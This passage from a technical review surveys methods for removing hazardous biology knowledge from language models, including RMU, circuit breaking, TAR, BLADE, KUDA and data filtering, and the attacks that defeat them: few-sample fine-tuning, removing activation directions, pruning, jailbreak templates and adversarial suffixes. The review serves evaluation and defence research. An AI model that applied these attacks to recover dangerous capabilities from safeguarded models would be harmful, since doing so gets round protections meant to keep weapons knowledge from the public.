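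The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal, so the first term becomes zero once no component in the old direction remains. The forget set here consists of harmful answers rather than documents on a subject. The method is meant to disrupt the model while it is producing such an answer, and it can leave the underlying facts available for harmless answers.

Developers can observe the mechanism of circuit breaking at work. The 2024 paper gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the opening of a harmful answer and compared its activations with and without circuit breakers. With them, the activations changed direction as intended and often grew much larger, which the training did not aim for. This is direct evidence that the mechanism operated on the prompts tested, but it doesn't show that every harmful prompt will trigger it.

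### Training against simulated tampering

None of these objectives takes account of what happens if someone fine-tunes the model afterwards. *Tampering Attack Resistance* (TAR), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), tries to. At each stage of training, the developer simulates several steps of a harmful fine-tuning attack, measures how harmful the attacked model has become, and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less. In symbols,

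$$L_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\left[L_{\text{harm}}\left(a(\theta)\right)\right] + \alpha L_r(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is a collection of simulated attacks, $a(\theta)$ are the weights after attack $a$, and $L_r$ measures the loss on retain data. The aim is to move the model to a region of possible weights from which fine-tuning makes little progress towards harmful behavior. The knowledge may still be there, but should be harder to reach.

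The 2024 paper tested TAR's biology safeguards against 26 fine-tuning attacks, which varied in learning rate, data and other settings and ran for 500 steps by default. Most of these attacks broke the earlier safeguards, but TAR withstood a wide range of them. It was less reliable when the attack updated only a small set of added weights or used learning rates unlike those in the simulations. This weakness is natural because the developer chooses $\mathcal{A}$ and an attacker can go outside it. The 2026 paper on open-weight defenses reports that simple attacks can still defeat methods of this kind.

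### What the newest methods achieve

*KUDA* compares several of these methods on WMDP-Bio. The table gives Fang and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B. Every method included a retain term. MMLU is a general-knowledge test on which guessing also scores 25%.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.8% | 58.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 27.1% | 33.0% |
| NPO | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| RMU | 29.2% | 56.9% |
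| KUDA | 29.9% | 57.1% |

Gradient ascent brings the model's biology score closest to the level of random guessing, but it also destroys most of the model's general knowledge. RMU and KUDA bring the score almost as low with little loss of other knowledge.

KUDA first looks for the layers that contribute most to recalling facts. It corrupts the model's input, restores one activation at a time, and records how much of the right answer's probability returns. It then edits one weight matrix in each selected layer, turning the activations on forget text away from their original direction. Before applying each update, it removes most of the part that would disturb retain text. It doesn't change the attention components, which combine information from different words.

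On Zephyr, KUDA does almost no better than RMU. The gap is much larger on the newer Qwen3-8B, which starts at 74.2% on WMDP-Bio and 73.0% on MMLU. RMU lowers these scores to 36.5% and 60.0%, and KUDA lowers them to 28.4% and 68.9%. Both methods do worse when the retain set contains harmless text close to the forgotten subject, as it would for a provider that wants to keep ordinary biology. MMLU then falls to 54.5% with KUDA and 51.9% with RMU.

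Fang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that KUDA removes 88.8% of the hazardous knowledge stored in Zephyr. The figure combines adjusted scores on the biology and cybersecurity questions, and measures how far the model's answers have moved towards guessing, not what remains in the weights.

*BLADE*, from August 2026, puts more effort into controlling when forgetting stops. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train the model to be uncertain about each token of the forget text, but only up to a limit:

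$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\ \tau \log V - H(p_t)\right)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $V$ is the size of the model's vocabulary. $H(p_t)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction at position $t$, which is highest, at $\log V$, when every token is equally likely. With $\tau = 0.7$, a token stops contributing once the entropy at its position reaches 70% of the maximum, which prevents the unlimited updates that make gradient ascent fail.

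Before each forgetting step, BLADE takes three steps of ordinary training on the retain set to repair earlier damage. It also sets a limit on the retain loss. If a forgetting step pushes the loss above that limit, the penalty rises quickly and later falls only a tenth as fast.

The next table compares BLADE with models trained without the forget set. For TOFU, the forget score is how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct wording. For the other two tests, which use the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles, the forget score is accuracy on questions about the forgotten text. Lower forget scores and higher retain scores count as better in BLADE's own evaluation.

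| Test | Forget: BLADE | Forget: retrained | Retain: BLADE | Retain: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10% forgotten | 0.039 | 0.379 | 0.593 | 0.591 |
| Harry Potter | 0.089 | 0.303 | 0.638 | 0.687 |
| BBC news | 0.545 | 0.324 | 0.490 | 0.552 |

The retain scores are good. The forget scores are harder to interpret, because on TOFU and Harry Potter BLADE scores well below the model retrained without the data. BLADE's combined score on TOFU is 0.803, against 0.677 for the retrained model, so a model can score higher by doing worse on the forgotten material than one that never saw it. Someone worried about weapons may not mind that, but these scores aren't evidence that the BLADE model resembles one that never saw the data. Its answers to forgotten questions are sometimes strings of non-words.

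BLADE removes too little of what the model learned from the news articles. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the forget and retain sets come from the same news source and are too alike. If they are right, BLADE may also struggle with biology, where dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap. They haven't tested whether it can remove a whole domain, such as unsafe biology.

A relearning attack, consisting of one pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten TOFU data, lowered BLADE's combined score by 69% on average and that of its strongest competitor, PDU, by 61%. These numbers come from a single random seed. They also don't show how much knowledge had stayed in the model. Measuring that would require running the same attack on a model retrained without that data.

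Lu and colleagues made that comparison for their own method, DareU. They train a classifier to estimate whether an answer draws on the forgotten data, then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that don't. On TOFU this gives a wording score of 0.407, close to the retrained model's 0.381, although the score on retained questions drops from 0.901 to 0.797. The classifier scores only what the model writes, so the forgetting objective doesn't specify how the weights should change. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on the forgotten data, the DareU model relearned it more slowly than the gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" models, but faster than the retrained model, so something had remained. They caution that DareU's objective may not certify that data has gone.

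BLADE leaves the knowledge in the model, and no attack is needed to show this. It freezes the original weights and puts all its changes into small added matrices, about 0.2% of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model. Anyone who can switch those matrices off gets the original model back. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes mistakes easy to reverse.

### When the weights stay secret

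The view is most likely to be right when a provider serves only the unlearned model, allows no customer fine-tuning, and keeps the weights from being stolen. Outsiders then can't run a relearning attack or remove BLADE's matrices, so the 69% fall is irrelevant to that deployment. If prompts also failed to bring out the capability, and the provider could demonstrate why, the capability would be disabled even though the weights still stored it.

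So resistance to prompt attacks matters a lot, and BLADE does fairly well on it. Two jailbreak templates, which are standard wordings for getting round a model's safeguards, recovered forgotten TOFU answers 2% to 3% of the time. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also searched for 20-token suffixes that would make the model give the right answer. They tested three models, each trained to forget a different amount of data, and the search succeeded on none, two and two of 25 questions. This result is encouraging because the search uses the model's gradients, which outsiders wouldn't have. But the sample is small. Even with no successes in 25 independent attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence. An attacker can also keep trying new methods.

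RMU did worse in a different test. Fang and colleagues used prompts that emphasise keywords to attack models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books or BBC articles. RMU's accuracy on the forgotten material rose sharply, to above that of the retrained model, while KUDA's stayed below it. Keeping the weights secret therefore wouldn't have been enough to protect the RMU models, and the test shows only that KUDA resisted this attack.

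The provider also has to consider everything connected to the model. Xu and colleagues note that search indexes, caches and an agent's stored memories can bring back information that was removed from the model. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology may read the missing material online if it can search the web. If the provider still offers the original model to approved users, a routing error could send ordinary users to it. Knight Capital's losses began when one server ran the wrong version of its software.

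Routine maintenance can also undo unlearning. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which removed information returned after fine-tuning on the retain set alone, or after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. KUDA showed no evident recovery at 8-bit or 4-bit precision, but its robustness tests did not include further fine-tuning. A provider that relies on unlearning would have to repeat its tests after every such change.

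## The view that this training only hides the capability

Critics of unlearning accept that the methods described above lower test scores, but they argue that the capability is only hidden. They reason that if a model needs weeks of pretraining to learn virology and only an hour of fine-tuning to recover it, the fine-tuning can't have supplied all of the knowledge. Most of it must have stayed in the weights, and unlearning had only stopped the model from using it.

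Fine-tuning a model on virology texts may uncover stored knowledge or teach it afresh. The model's score rises in both cases, so the score alone can't be used to tell them apart. The most useful experiments are therefore those that give the model little chance to learn the material.

### Recovery from ten samples

In 2024, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* compared three versions of Zephyr-7B, one treated with RMU, one with NPO, and one with refusal training on the hazardous subjects. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio, and the treated models scored between 27.9% and 29.9%. The researchers then fine-tuned each treated model on ten samples from the retain set, which covers general biology without the hazardous material. Scores rose to 61.6% for the RMU model, 57.0% for the refusal-trained model, and 52.7% for the NPO model.

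Ten samples of ordinary biology can't contain the answers to 1,273 questions about dangerous biology, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights. RMU also held up slightly worse here than refusal training, the method it was supposed to improve on.

Another attack left the model's weights unchanged. The researchers computed the average direction in which each treatment had shifted the model's activations at each layer, and removed that direction while the model ran. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, as high as the original. This is stronger evidence than fine-tuning gives that the model still stored the knowledge, because the attack involves no further training and an average direction can hold little information about the answers.

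The same attack raised the NPO model's score to only 45.1%. O'Brien and colleagues got about the same score by always choosing the longest option, so it is hard to say whether any knowledge came back. NPO may have removed more than RMU did, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

### Facts that the attacker doesn't supply

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a cleaner way to rule out the possibility that retraining simply teaches the model the facts again. Suppose a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If an attacker fine-tunes it on that fact, it will then give the right year, but so would a model that never contained the fact. Deeb and Roger therefore split the unlearned facts at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$. They unlearn both sets, retrain the model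 on $T$, and test it only on $V$. The facts must be independent, so that those in $T$ don't help in guessing those in $V$. If retraining on $T$ still improves the answers on $V$, the information has to come from the weights.

They applied this to Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each experiment used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They measured

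$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Guessing inflates this figure, however. If the original model scores 65% on a four-option test, a model that guesses has a recovery rate of 38%. In that case, once guessing is subtracted, a recovery rate of 88% would still mean that about 80% of the lost knowledge came back.

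Deeb and Roger also checked that retraining on $T$ doesn't teach $V$. They made up a list of people with random birth years and trained a model on four fifths of it. The model, which had not previously been trained on any of these people, scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above guessing. The check works for birthdays, but for real events and biology, training on some questions may help a model more in answering others.

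One result with the birthdays favoured unlearning. When Deeb and Roger taught them to the model by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning stores information more superficially than pretraining does, which makes it easier to remove. If they are right, tests on TOFU, including those of BLADE and DareU, are too lenient, because models learn its fictitious authors through fine-tuning.

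To see whether their test detects hiding, they built a model that was certain to contain hidden knowledge. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the others back up to 83%.

A model can pass this test and still have the information. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering the facts in $T$ might leave those in $V$ hidden. Deeb and Roger also say the method doesn't extend to skills such as programming, because practice on some exercises helps with others.

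### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tried a much wider range of attacks. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using biology papers from the WMDP forget set, and saved eight versions of the model per method during training. They also included a TAR model that its developers had already released, for a total of 65 models.

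Five of the 11 attacks used prompts alone. The other six tampered with the model: two disturbed its activations, one deleted weights, and three fine-tuned it, one of these on harmless Wikipedia text. Each attack had to work for all questions at once, so it couldn't succeed by forcing one particular answer.

The table covers six of the nine rows that Che and colleagues report, starting with the original model, and gives the WMDP-Bio scores for the best version from each. The last column measures how well the model writes long answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Representation rerouting is the same method as circuit breaking, and ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) is another unlearning method.

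| Method | Before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting gave the best balance between lowering the model's biology score and keeping its other abilities. Prompt attacks raised that score by only two points, but tampering with the weights raised it to 0.66, close to the original model's 0.71 under the same kind of attack. Almost all of the tested knowledge was therefore inaccessible through prompts but recoverable by someone with the weights.

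The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For each method that left the model usable, they reversed at least 30 points of the apparent forgetting. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points.

TAR is the exception, as its score rose only to 0.36. Its developers had trained it against simulated fine-tuning, so some resistance was expected. But the model could hardly write, scoring 0.12 for long answers, compared with 0.78 for the original. Che and colleagues therefore call its robustness unremarkable. That may be a little harsh, since the gradient-ascent model wrote just as badly and its score still recovered to 0.67, so poor fluency alone doesn't explain TAR's resistance. Still, nobody would want to deploy a model that writes this badly, and the experiment can't show whether a usable version of TAR would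 also resist fine-tuning.

Che and colleagues also recommend tampering attacks for testing closed models. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a confidential set of prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. A provider can therefore fine-tune its own model to get a cautious estimate of what prompts might bring out.

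For representation rerouting, that estimate would be very cautious, at 0.66 against the 0.28 that prompts achieved. But other prompts could score higher than 0.28. In the 2024 experiments on Zephyr, a prompt attack designed to get around RMU raised the score from 29.9% to 53.9%, while the five general attacks got Che and colleagues' RMU model only to 0.34. The comparison is rough because the two base models differ, but it suggests that a prompt attack fitted to the method can do much better than a general one. All 65 models also came from a single base model, and others may behave differently.

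### Recognised facts and broken programs

In the newest of these studies, *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (November 2026), Proud and Fram of the AI company Reflection examined whether a developer who discovers a dangerous capability in a finished open-weight model could still remove it. They required the edit to remove the capability, survive attacks by people with the weights, and leave neighbouring skills intact. They used facts and the programming language Perl as harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, mostly in the model Qwen3-8B. None of the methods they tested met all three requirements.

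For facts, the result depended on how Proud and Fram asked. They trained two copies of the model to refuse 159 geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?", and both copies refused every one. They then had a much smaller model propose candidate answers and asked the two copies to say yes or no to each. When the right answer was among the candidates, the copies picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the model without this training.

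This shows that the facts survived, but not that the attack is useful. Over all 159 questions, the treated models found the right answer 83.7% of the time, slightly less often than simply taking the small model's most frequent proposal (85.2%). The pattern was clearer with RMU. After the deepest edits, the models ranked the correct completion first for only 47% to 60% of the facts, but when Proud and Fram ranked the candidates by the probability of a "yes", the right answer came first every time. These edits also damaged other abilities more than the two researchers allowed.

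Removing skills failed in a different way. Proud and Fram asked for Perl programs and counted how many passed a set of tests. When they applied RMU to all 36 layers, the pass rate declined slowly from 94% to 46% over 367 training steps, then fell to 11% in the next six. Such a sudden drop makes it hard to stop the edit at the right moment. In five later runs, they tried to stop automatically once the model had lost enough of its Perl ability, but three runs damaged Bash, a related language, before reaching that point.

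Editing a single layer did less damage to the model's other skills. In all five runs, the researchers could stop at a point where the model had lost a little over half of its Perl performance and kept its other skills within the limits. But when they fine-tuned these five models on eight examples, each regained at least half of the Perl performance it had lost.

Proud and Fram tried four methods that first locate a capability in the model and then edit it there, and none clearly beat edits made without that search. One of the four could lower accuracy on facts about film directors by only 20 to 24 percentage points before it damaged neighbouring facts. Plain RMU lowered it by about 70, though they hadn't checked RMU's side effects for a reduction that large. Part of the reason may be that a model's representations of quite different things overlap, as Li, Zhu and colleagues observe in *Protecting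 Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026).

Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning applied to a finished model "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today", where a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use. They tested the removal of Perl from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to larger models or to subjects such as virology. Still, a method that can't cleanly remove Perl seems unlikely to work on a subject that is harder to separate from useful knowledge.

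### Edits that vanish when the weights are saved

Training software usually keeps each weight as a 32-bit number, but developers often release and run the finished model in a 16-bit format called bf16. Near 0.0123, for example, bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart. If unlearning moves a weight by less than half that gap, saving the model in bf16 rounds it back to its original value. In general, rounding erases changes smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's size.

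Proud and Fram measured the effect in early runs with gradient ascent and a variant of NPO. In the saved models, the drop in the probability of correct Perl answers was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller than in the 32-bit versions. A developer who tests a model during training could therefore release one that has forgotten much less. (The 16-bit tests also used less precise arithmetic, so rounding of the stored weights may not be the whole cause.)

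Quantization to 8 or 4 bits makes the gaps between available values even wider, so it can undo larger edits. This is consistent with the earlier reports of unlearned information returning after quantization.

Rounding to 16 bits also erases much of what mild attacks recover. In one eight-example attack on a Perl-edited model, 82% of the recovery disappeared in 16-bit evaluation (uncertainty range 51% to 107%). Attacks that changed the weights more kept almost all of their gains, and an attacker can run the model at full precision anyway. So rounding offers no protection, but it can mislead a tester who tries only mild attacks on the 16-bit model. As in aviation, where compilers cause a similar problem, the developer has to test the version that will run, and here also the versions an attacker could make from it.

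### Why the capability comes back

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) offered an early explanation in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small networks on tasks simple enough that they could trace how the networks solved them. They trained one network to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*. Every fine-tuning example had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. Its internals suggested that it did something like this.

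Jain and colleagues call such an addition a *wrapper*. The network still runs the old computation, and fine-tuning changes only how it uses the result. When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the network went back to counting *a*. Larger training steps sometimes changed the underlying computation too, so fine-tuning often produces a wrapper, but not always.

Their more realistic test used small language models that write children's stories. They took models that could write plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they gave the same final training to models that had never been trained on twists. Before this final training, one of the treated models and its comparison model both wrote twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 training steps the treated model was at 56% and the comparison model at 31%, and after 300 steps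 they were at 69% and 44%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the samples were small. But the training loss shows the same gap, and the comparison models' loss never got as low as that of the treated models.

RMU also shows signs of something like a wrapper. In the 2024 experiments on Zephyr, pruning 0.9% of the weights raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 54.0%.

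Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a more mathematical account. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. A few *dominant components* accounted for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of *minor components*. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations in the original model, after unlearning and after relearning, and let $v_k$ be the direction of component $k$. The share of the change that relearning reverses along this direction is

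$$R_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

A value of 1 means that relearning completely reversed the change from unlearning, and 0 means that the change is still in place. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and that relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes but much less of the change in the minor components.

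They also derive this pattern from a simplified model of training, in which

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, t}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, $t$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose an attack has reversed 90% of the change along one component. Along another with a hundredth of the variance, the formula gives about 2%. The intuition is that many texts share the dominant directions, so almost any similar text pushes the activations back along them. The minor directions carry details of particular texts, and the pushes from different texts tend to cancel out.

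This would explain why a few samples of general biology can undo RMU. But the formula uses a linear approximation, and real training is not linear.

### Moving the edit into the minor components

If unlearning fails because it changes the directions that are easiest to restore, a developer could try changing the others. That is the idea of Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which Xiao and colleagues propose in the same paper. Before computing the unlearning loss, they remove the dominant part of each activation:

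$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation, and the other $K-1$ vectors are the strongest components. The loss then depends only on what remains after these directions are removed, so training mainly pushes the minor components to change.

Xiao and colleagues combine this with existing methods, including RMU and MLP Breaking, which turns the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction, much as circuit breaking does. They also add CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), which removes dominant directions from each weight update. They then run Deeb and Roger's test. The original model scored 64.0% on their WMDP-Bio questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

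| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on $T$ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The model in the last row is the best answer so far to the critics. It still performs close to chance after the attack that recovered 88% or more in 2024, and it has lost almost none of its general knowledge.

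CIR, however, accounts for most of the improvement. By itself, MCU lowers the score after the attack by little more than one point, while CIR lowers it by 29. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR lowers the score by another three points, and adding it to RMU and CIR lowers it by another eight. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty of their own test at up to 5.5 points, so the three-point drop alone could be noise. It is probably real, because MCU also helps on the cybersecurity questions and in two other model families. But the result depends on the settings. When Xiao and colleagues left the average activation out of the removed part, the score after the attack was 35.4%, worse than without MCU.

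*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports similar resistance for another method, JensUn. The researchers used it to make a model unlearn facts on five topics, then retrained the model on two of those topics. Even after 1,000 steps of retraining, the model could answer only 9 of 60 questions on the other three.

Neither result covers all the ways a capability can come back. Xiao and colleagues tested relearning and one attack adapted to their method, but they list jailbreak prompts and quantization as future work. So far, only MCU's inventors have tested it. RMU also resisted the prompt attacks its developers tried, until other researchers designed one specifically for RMU that worked.

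### How much fast relearning proves

The experiments above differ in how well they rule out the possibility that the model learned the answers during the test rather than recovering them, and some evidence suggests that researchers have been too quick to blame unlearning. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors, and its accuracy on questions about the other authors improved significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have remembered the answers, and the questions must contain patterns that help a model guess. An attack on an unlearned model could exploit the same patterns and look like it had recovered knowledge.

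WMDP-Bio has at least one such pattern, which is that the longest option is often right. Retraining on some of its questions might teach a model to pick long answers, and that alone could raise the score into the forties. The 49.8% for RMU in the last table is therefore weaker evidence of stored knowledge than the 58.8% for MLP Breaking. But retraining doesn't always teach a model to do this, since the best model in the table stayed at 26.4%.

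How much capability appears to return also depends on how answers are scored. Fine-tuning restored the original accuracy on WMDP-Bio when Feng and colleagues took the most probable letter as the model's answer, but not when they compared the probabilities of the written answers, especially for models treated with NPO. The prompt attack that brought RMU to 53.9% reached only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. Someone planning an attack needs written answers, so the letter scores may exaggerate how much of the dangerous capability returns.

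Fine-tuning can also repair damage unrelated to the forgotten subject. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent had damaged a copy of Zephyr so badly that its general accuracy was 26%. A relearning attack raised accuracy on the forgotten material by 17 percentage points, but it also repaired the model more broadly, raising general accuracy to 55%.

These objections weaken some experiments much more than others. They don't explain how removing one direction per layer restored RMU's full score. They also don't explain a result in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), where fine-tuning on the biology part of WMDP also restored forgotten knowledge of cybersecurity, which biology texts don't teach. Most of the models in Che and colleagues' study had kept their general knowledge, so there was no collapse for fine-tuning to repair. For RMU and similar methods, it looks safe to conclude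 that knowledge from pretraining stays in the weights.

The reverse inference, that a capability has gone because relearning was slow, is much less safe. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a small model to suppress a memorised secret. Fifty steps of training on background text did not bring the secret back, but a simple classifier could still detect it perfectly in the activations, and one training step on the secret itself restored it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on sentences with the same structure as the forgotten ones revived more of the forgotten material than training on sentences about the same topic, so a tester who picks texts by subject may miss the attack that works.

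Removal is hardest to distinguish from hiding when the capability is a skill. A model that has really lost Perl but retains Python and Bash should relearn Perl faster than a model never trained on any programs, because the three languages have much in common. Proud and Fram had no version of Qwen3-8B trained without Perl, so they can't say how much Perl such a model would have learned from eight examples. Their result shows that the edit can be undone with little training, which is what matters for someone releasing the weights, but it doesn't show how much of the Perl skill remained after the edit.

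Helping with weapons is partly a skill of this kind, since it draws on general biology and laboratory reasoning that nobody wants to remove. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that an attacker who trains for long enough can recover the knowledge after every method, so the methods differ in how quickly it returns. Judging that speed requires comparison with a model that never learned the material, but all 65 of Che and colleagues' models descend from one that had.

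## The view that a capability must be kept out or kept separate during training

If a model has never learned how to reconstruct a virus, nobody has to show that a later edit removed the knowledge. Data filtering is meant to achieve this by keeping the dangerous text out of training. Gradient routing is meant to confine what the model learns from such text to a part of the network that can be removed.

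A model trained on perfectly filtered data is the reference model, so it lacks the capability by definition. Real filters miss some dangerous text and remove some useful text, and most of the disagreement is about how much these errors matter.

### Filtering out whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues needed a filter that could run over hundreds of millions of documents with little computation, so they built one in two stages. They had the language model Llama 3.3 70B list key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. The first stage searched for these terms and kept documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining data. A small classifier then judged the rest. They had trained it on 198,184 labelled documents to tell weapons-related biology from general biology and other text. Running it took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

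The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the key terms had flagged. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and 9.36% in a final phase with more specialised text. Another version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96% there. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

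Before any tampering, filtering did not clearly beat circuit breaking. The filtered models scored at chance when the test presented each answer separately, but circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score slightly more than filtering did. Neither method harmed general knowledge much.

Filtered models and circuit-broken models responded differently to fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the WMDP biology documents for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, although this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had withstood. The researchers also fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge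 and filtering keeps it out, because training on unrelated text can uncover stored facts but can't supply missing ones.

One attack was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the activations that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes during the real test. The changes did not raise scores when the answers were presented separately. The researchers suspect that the attack made the models better at guessing from the options.

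Another experiment suggests that guessing affects these scores. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that false beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance, so they had a language model rewrite the WMDP documents with false information and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them pick likely answers.

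Ten thousand steps is not a high barrier in absolute terms. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would require rarer expertise. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much such material an attacker would need.

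Filtering also seems to work better for some capabilities than others. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which require no particular fact. Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt.

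### Filtering out individual tokens

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole page, even if only one paragraph is about disease. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted French phrases.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing weapons knowledge. A classifier with 224 million parameters labels each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it. *Loss masking* leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. *Removal* also replaces them with a blank marker, so they never enter the model's input. For the same reduction in medical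 knowledge, filtering tokens harmed biology knowledge less than filtering documents did.

To measure the damage, they use a *compute slowdown*. A model's loss on medical text says how badly it predicts that text, and the loss falls as training compute grows. The slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C}{C_0(\ell)}$$

where $C$ is the compute that went into the filtered model, $\ell$ is its loss on medical text, and $C_0(\ell)$ is the compute with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss. Rathi and Radford find $C_0$ by plotting the unfiltered models' losses against their compute, both on logarithmic scales, and joining the points with straight lines.

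Suppose unfiltered models reach a loss of 4 on medical text with $10^{17}$ training operations and 3 with $10^{19}$. A filtered model uses $10^{20}$ operations and reaches 3.46. On a logarithmic scale, 3.46 is halfway between 3 and 4, so an unfiltered model would need about $10^{18}$ operations to match it. The filtered model therefore predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1% of its compute, which is a 100-fold slowdown.

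In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

The 7,000 figure is less certain than it looks, because it probably depends on extrapolating beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. Under the training rule they followed, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so their largest model used about 900 times as much compute as their smallest, which had 61 million parameters. An unfiltered model with one 7,000th of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in the series.

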